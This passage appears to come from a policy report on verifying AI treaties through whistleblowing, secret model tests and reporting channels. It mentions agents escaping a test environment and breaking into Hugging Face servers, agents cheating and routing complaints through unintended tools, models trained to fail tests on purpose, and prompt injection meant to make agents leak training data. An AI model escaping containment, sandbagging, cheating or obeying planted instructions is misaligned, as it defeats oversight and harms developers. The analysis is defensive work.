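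Warhead inspectors can also compare an object with a reference warhead, but then they have to establish that the reference is genuine. Kimpson points out that the recording of permitted work raises the same difficulty. An engineer who was in the building when the Verifier made the recording could help, because they may know that the chips were secretly training at the time and could report it without describing the model.

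### Secret tests that could spy

To test whether the chips answered the declared queries, the Verifier can publish the whole procedure in advance and keep secret only which records it will check. If the insider alleges that a declared model is itself forbidden, for example because it can help design biological weapons, the Verifier needs secret tests. If the Prover knew the questions beforehand, it could train the model to answer them wrongly and appear harmless.

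But a Prover that can't see the questions can't tell what they are for. A supposed test for knowledge of biological weapons might instead return "fail" whenever a model uses a particular training method. The rival would then learn something valuable from what looked like a routine treaty check. Harack and colleagues treat this as a version of the "who watches the watchers" problem.

Limiting the test's output reduces how much it can leak, as with yes-or-no questions to employees. Sixty separate verdicts could give a malicious Verifier up to 60 bits, while a single combined verdict gives it one. Baker and colleagues also suggest running the secret test inside a program that the Prover has reviewed. The program could let the test query the model but not read individual weights. They warn that letting people devise tests as they go is riskier than running fixed ones.

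Harack and colleagues recommend making the testing system transparent while keeping the test content secret. They also call for work on "meta-evaluations", ways to show that a private test does what its owner says and nothing else. For example, the two sides could prepare pairs of practice models with the same biological knowledge but different training methods, and run the secret test on both. If one passes and the other fails, the test is probably measuring the method. Harack and colleagues accept that meta-evaluations may never be perfect. One reason is that the Prover can't include its most valuable method in a practice model without exposing it to the test. A malicious test might also detect the practice models and do only what its owner claims until it is run on the real model.

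The Verifier could also deposit a hash of each test before using it and let neutral reviewers inspect the test after it is retired. This might deter a state from using a test to steal secrets, though it would not recover a secret already stolen. The reviewers would see only the test, not the model, so they could not reveal the Prover's technology. If they revealed the test's questions, the Verifier would have to replace any similar tests still in use.

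## Estimating whether insiders would report and whether a state could prevent it

Inspectors can confirm a covert training run only if they know where to look, and that often depends on an insider telling them. The earlier calculations used a 5% chance of reporting for each of 30 witnesses. The 5% figure is invented, and no study provides a real one, because a researcher would have to know how many people noticed a violation and kept quiet.

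### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

The closest thing to a measurement comes from Beri and Baker, who drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Beri and Baker usually spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews and news reports. They give a range where they could not establish a fact. For example, they put the share of whistleblowers who suffered retaliation at 57% to 67%, because 17 of the 30 certainly did and three cases were unclear.

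| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation they reported | At least 90% |
| Had an apparent moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| First reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing | At least 67% |
| Suffered retaliation of some kind | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
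| Made their first report to an outsider | 50% |
| Made their last report to an outsider | At least 83% |

An insider who takes six months to decide whether to report is quick by the standards of this sample, but a covert run that lasts only 90 days would be over by then. Slow witnesses are more useful for exposing hidden clusters, since the building is still there a year later.

All 30 people eventually succeeded in reporting, so the sample can't show what distinguishes them from colleagues who said nothing or weren't believed. They are also famous, which probably distorts some figures more than others. Whistleblowers who stay anonymous seldom become famous, so the fact that only four of the 30 sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it, doesn't show that insiders don't care about it. Retaliation may also be overrepresented, because a dismissal or a death threat makes a better news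 story. Beri and Baker acknowledge these biases, and point out that studies without the bias towards fame also found moral motives and a gradual move to outside recipients.

Nearly three quarters of the cases are American, which limits what a Verifier can infer from them about an engineer in Russia or China. The sample is also small, so even if it were representative, the 57% figure would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

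### From the first report to the last

Fifteen of the 30 people first reported to someone inside their organisation. At least 25 made their last report to someone outside it. At most five people therefore finished inside, so at least ten of the 15 who started inside later reported outside.

That suggests people look for another audience when the first one does nothing. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, written by a journalist who worked on the Snowden documents at the *Guardian*, reports that in the journalist's experience, almost all whistleblowers who approached the media had already tried an official channel without success. If AI engineers behave the same way, an unresponsive treaty office could cause the public leaks it is meant to prevent.

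But the figures don't prove this. "Outside" includes regulators as well as newspapers, so the ten people did not all leak to the public. Some may have gone outside because their employer punished them, not because it ignored them. The selection of cases also exaggerates the pattern. Suppose 1,000 people report a problem internally, their employers fix 900 of the problems, 50 people give up and 50 go outside. A list of famous whistleblowers would include some of the last 50 and almost none of the others. Nearly everyone on the list would have reported internally and then gone outside, although only 5% of the 1,000 did.

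A treaty office could test whether prompt replies keep people from taking their reports elsewhere by promising such replies at some sites a year before others, then comparing how many people at each later did so. It should answer its messages without waiting for the result, since replying takes little effort and nobody can make a training method secret again once it is published.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

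A dispute in autumn 2026 showed how easily contact with outsiders may become dangerous. On 1 October OpenAI said that it had fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had all been posting about AI safety (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026). The *Wall Street Journal*, which broke the story, reported that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026).

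An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that an investigation found the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). After the researchers published a letter about their dismissal, the company said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It called the matter a breach of trust but did not specify what they had shared.

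Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. The letter said that Balesni, who was working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The three feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the firings had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely.

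*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), an opinion article by three advocates for whistleblowers, gives more of the researchers' side. In that account, Wang accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

The case shows the weakness of letting an employee decide what to remove and the employer decide afterwards whether that was enough. If both sides had agreed beforehand on a list of permitted facts, a neutral reader could have checked the messages against it. The case doesn't test a treaty channel, because nobody has said that the three were reporting a breach of an AI agreement.

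Dismissals can also make uninvolved people less likely to report. If dismissals at a company halved each witness's probability of reporting, from 5% to 2.5%, the chance that at least one of 30 witnesses reports would fall from 79% to 53%.

### Making the protected channel the one people use

An engineer who has found a violation can stay silent, use the protected channel, or go to a journalist. The treaty can make the protected channel more attractive by offering people who use it money, safety, advice and a reply.

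Paying whistleblowers would probably increase reporting. Beri and Baker found a financial motive in 27% of their cases, although only four people had used a procedure that could have paid them a reward. They cite a review of experiments which found that rewards increase reporting. The evidence is mixed on whether payment weakens moral motives. They recommend paying whistleblowers a share of the penalty, as the SEC does, and suggest a larger share than the SEC's 10–30% for AI because whistleblowers may give up very lucrative careers. The reward must be smaller than the penalty, or a company and an employee could arrange a violation, report it, and split the profit.

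To estimate roughly how large a reward might need to be, suppose an engineer would lose $2 million in company shares if fired, and has a 25% chance of being fired after reporting. The expected loss is $500,000. If inspectors have a 50% chance of confirming the report, the reward has to be $1 million just to cover that loss. If the reward is 10% of the penalty, the penalty has to be $10 million, much less than the roughly $600 million that 20,000 chips cost. But sanctions against a state may not raise any money, so the treaty's members would need to pay into a fund.

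Rewards can also work against minimal disclosure. If the office pays more for better evidence, insiders will collect documents. The office should pay the same for a form that leads inspectors to a hidden cluster as for a folder of training logs about that cluster, and pay nothing extra for technical secrets it didn't ask for.

In response to the usual objection that rewards attract false reports, Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed. If false accusations regularly led to penalties, companies would expect punishment whether or not they complied, and would have less reason to comply. The office should therefore offer rewards only if it checks tips well.

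A reward does little to help an insider who is in prison. Four people in the sample received death threats, including three who worked for private companies. For such cases the researchers recommend witness protection, and for foreign witnesses the S visa, which the United States grants to some informants. US law allows at most 250 S visas a year for informants themselves, mainly for help with criminal and terrorism cases, so an AI treaty would need its own arrangement. That arrangement should settle where the engineer's family will live before the engineer reports anything, because the Prover may close the border afterwards.

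Before reporting, many people need to know whether what they saw is a violation, and stress may make that harder to decide. Beri and Baker cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, half of whom had stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. They propose an advice body that could tell an employee whether there is reasonable cause to report. Independent advisers have offered something similar to AI staff, but a commenter on *Safety consultations for AI lab employees* warned that people would risk a lot by talking to them, and that the job needed someone with a long reputation for discretion. The treaty's intermediary could employ the advisers, who could answer most questions from the type of violation and the rough number of chips, without hearing how the model works.

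The office should then tell the engineer what happened to the report. The EU's Whistleblower Directive requires an acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months, but a 90-day run would be over by then. A treaty office could acknowledge the report the same day and post a weekly status of "checking", "passed on", "need more" or "closed". A spy who read the status would learn very little, but the engineer would know that somebody is dealing with the report.

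Who runs the channel also affects whether anyone uses it. Transformer points out that OpenAI's internal channel sends complaints through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them.

### How well a state could keep the secret

Baker and colleagues count whistleblowing among their six layers of verification partly because a frontier model usually involves hundreds of people. They add that cheating the technical layers requires more accomplices, because someone has to tamper with the chips or find a flaw in their security, and few people can do that. One academic they interviewed put the number of hardware security researchers in the United States at 100 to 200, so a Verifier might be able to offer most of them a chance to report. Hiding a data centre from satellites by building it underwater would mean hiring one of a handful of specialist firms. Even so, Baker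 and colleagues doubt that any incentives would work against a state that used only a few loyal, closely watched people and divided the work among them.

Harack and colleagues see people as a weaker basis for verification than computing hardware, which they consider the easiest input to govern. They think monitoring the relevant people is probably infeasible. Some of this caution may come from their deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty may need to cover. But monitoring people is different from receiving reports they volunteer, so these doubts about monitoring don't settle whether an insider would report a violation.

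The table shows how much depends on the assumptions, using the same method as for the one-bit reports.

| Chance that each person reports | 5 people know | 30 people know | 300 people know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 79% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 5% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 3% | 26% |

If each of 300 witnesses has even a 1% chance of reporting, at least one report is likely, unless intimidation silences everyone at once. If there is a 50% chance that the state has frightened the whole project into silence, the probability of a report can't exceed 50%, however many people know. Having hundreds of witnesses is therefore less reassuring in a state that can imprison their relatives than at a company, where a manager can threaten only so many people.

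Secrecy has held for years in some large state programmes and failed in others. The Soviet agency Biopreparat had existed for about 15 years and employed tens of thousands of people before Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989. Few of them knew the whole programme, and they had no safe way to report it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, also divided its work and watched its staff, yet Klaus Fuchs and several others gave its secrets to the Soviet Union. They leaked the technology itself, which is the worst kind of failure for a reporting channel.

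People in modern secret agencies sometimes report wrongdoing. Intelligence was the most common industry in Beri and Baker's sample, with 20% of the cases, and the US National Security Agency appears three times. This is evidence that secrecy doesn't always work, at least in a country with a free press. But we can't use such lists to estimate how often secrecy works, because they leave out every secret that was kept.

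For a state project, the Verifier should therefore treat a report as valuable but put little weight on silence. Suppose the probability of a violation is 2% before anyone has had a chance to report, and ignore false reports. Hearing nothing lowers that probability to about 0.4% if the channel would catch a real violation 79% of the time, but only to 1.9% if it would catch one 3% of the time.

A reporting channel can hinder a state even if no insider ever uses it. To prevent reports, the state has to exclude capable people whose loyalty it doubts and stop teams from sharing information with each other. These precautions probably slow the work, though nobody has measured by how much.

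### When AI systems do most of the work

Automation could leave fewer people who know about a violation. This is already a practical concern, because by late 2026 AI systems were writing most of the code at leading developers. If each person who knows about a covert run has a 5% chance of reporting it, reducing their number from 30 to five lowers the chance of at least one report from 79% to 23%. To bring it back to 79%, each of the five would need a 26% chance of reporting.

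The loss is uneven. Baker and colleagues expect people to still lead organisations, build and maintain data centres, and perhaps oversee AI systems. If 20 builders, technicians and suppliers know about a hidden cluster in addition to the five researchers, and each of the 25 has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 72%. Builders can't help detect false statements about what a declared cluster computed, so as research teams shrink, the Verifier will have to rely more on sensors and on re-running declared work to detect them.

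### AI agents as whistleblowers

The AI systems that replace human witnesses might report violations themselves. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with a violation and to try to report it. A Prover could skip or undo this training, but whoever made that decision could become a human witness.

AI agents would often have good access to evidence. *AIs as Whistleblowers* notes that agents doing AI research can read a company's files and internal messages, while AI monitors can read the logs of people and other AI systems. It proposes that agents report evidence of misconduct through the company's internal channel without telling the user. According to the essay, it is unclear whether current systems can investigate such evidence well, but developers could probably train them to do so.

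Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) reported in September that two new hotlines let AI agents report suspected misbehaviour by other agents. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, created one of them, the AI Contact Hotline, for agents with limited internet access. The other also takes reports from people, according to Syzov's *Агенти ШІ тепер можуть робити доноси один на одного* (2026, in Ukrainian; "AI agents can now inform on one another").

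Syzov also describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on mathematical problems. One agent found a loophole, and cheating spread through the group. But some agents resisted by checking the fake proofs, warning others and complaining to the organisers, and eventually 24 agents were opposing the cheating while 14 were cheating. When the complaints got no support, agents sent them through a tool meant for reporting software faults. So agents will sometimes report other agents without much encouragement. The experiment doesn't show that they would report the company that trained them and can retrain them.

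Reporting by agents could also leak secrets on a large scale. An engineer may remember a few training methods, but an agent with access to the code can copy all of it into a message within seconds. An agent that found an official tool inadequate might look for another way to send its report, as those in the experiment did. A rival could also hide instructions in a web page or shared software, telling any agent that reads them to send the training configuration to a fake hotline. These risks would give a frontier developer's security staff good reason to block a general hotline.

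A safer design would give the agent only the fixed form, with a site, dates and a range of chips. Ordinary software outside the agent's control would send the form to one address and reject everything else. The cleared intermediary would look for a human witness or a log before passing anything on. It should count a thousand reports from copies of one model as a single report, since the copies may all misread the same rule. If a company's agents completed a million tasks a day and wrongly reported only one in 100,000, the office would still get ten false reports a day from that company alone.

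### Testing a channel before anyone needs it

Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and adversarial testing of the technical layers of verification. A reporting channel also needs to be piloted and adversarially tested, and most of that work requires no new technology.

A neutral tester can begin by planting invented reports and checking whether they reach the Verifier. If a national office buries 30% of the reports it receives, ten planted reports have a 97% chance of exposing it. If 60 planted reports all arrive, the true rate of loss is probably below 5%. The test works only if the office can't tell planted reports from real ones. Some planted reports must accuse the government itself, because a government will mostly want to bury reports that embarrass it. The tester should deposit a sealed list of the tests in advance and cancel each one before anybody contacts the Prover. Every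 file that mentions a planted report must then be corrected, or someone could later mistake a cluster of invented reports for corroboration of a real accusation.

A leak audit tests whether the reporting channel leaks secrets. The tester gives the intermediary an invented account containing, say, 20 protected facts, and the intermediary produces its usual short finding. One group of AI engineers tries to recover the facts from the finding and public information, while a second group has only the public information. If both groups guess the facts equally well, the finding did not help reveal them. The tester can also put a different false code name in each office's copy. If one of those names appears in a rival's files or in a newspaper, the tester can tell which office leaked it.

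The audit should also test whether insiders can be identified. Volunteers could file dummy reports during routine visits, and the company's security team could try to name them from network logs, camera footage and visiting times. With 96 visitors and one dummy report a week, random guessing would succeed about once in two years, so correctly naming three of the first 20 volunteers would reveal a serious flaw.

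Two companies could then try the whole process together before any treaty exists. Each could leave a harmless cluster out of a practice declaration, tell about 30 employee volunteers, and have a neutral intermediary handle the reports. The trial would show how long each step takes and which facts the companies' lawyers refuse to release. Because the volunteers risk nothing, their reporting rate would not indicate how many people would report a real violation.

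| Measure | Bad sign | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who can say how to report | Few know | Knowing about a channel isn't the same as trusting it |
| Time from report to short finding | Weeks | Staff may rush easy cases to improve the average |
| Planted reports that arrive | Any pattern in the losses | The office may recognise the tests |
| Protected facts that outsiders recover | More than from public information | A real rival may know more than the test group |
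| Reporters who suffer retaliation within a year | Any | People who fear retaliation may not admit to it |
| People who go public after using the channel | A rising share | Some would have gone public anyway |

The number of reports is a poor measure by itself, since a year without any could mean that everyone complied or that everyone was afraid to report. Outcomes are more informative, but AI companies have been slow to disclose them. *Call on AI companies*, a campaign post written when only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy, noted that no major AI company published data on how well its reporting channel worked. Karl Koch of AIWI told Transformer that companies should publish how often staff use their channels and how they resolve the reports. A treaty office could publish the same figures, but it should combine them across many sites. If it announced one report from a site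 where five people knew about the violation, the Prover would have only five people to question.
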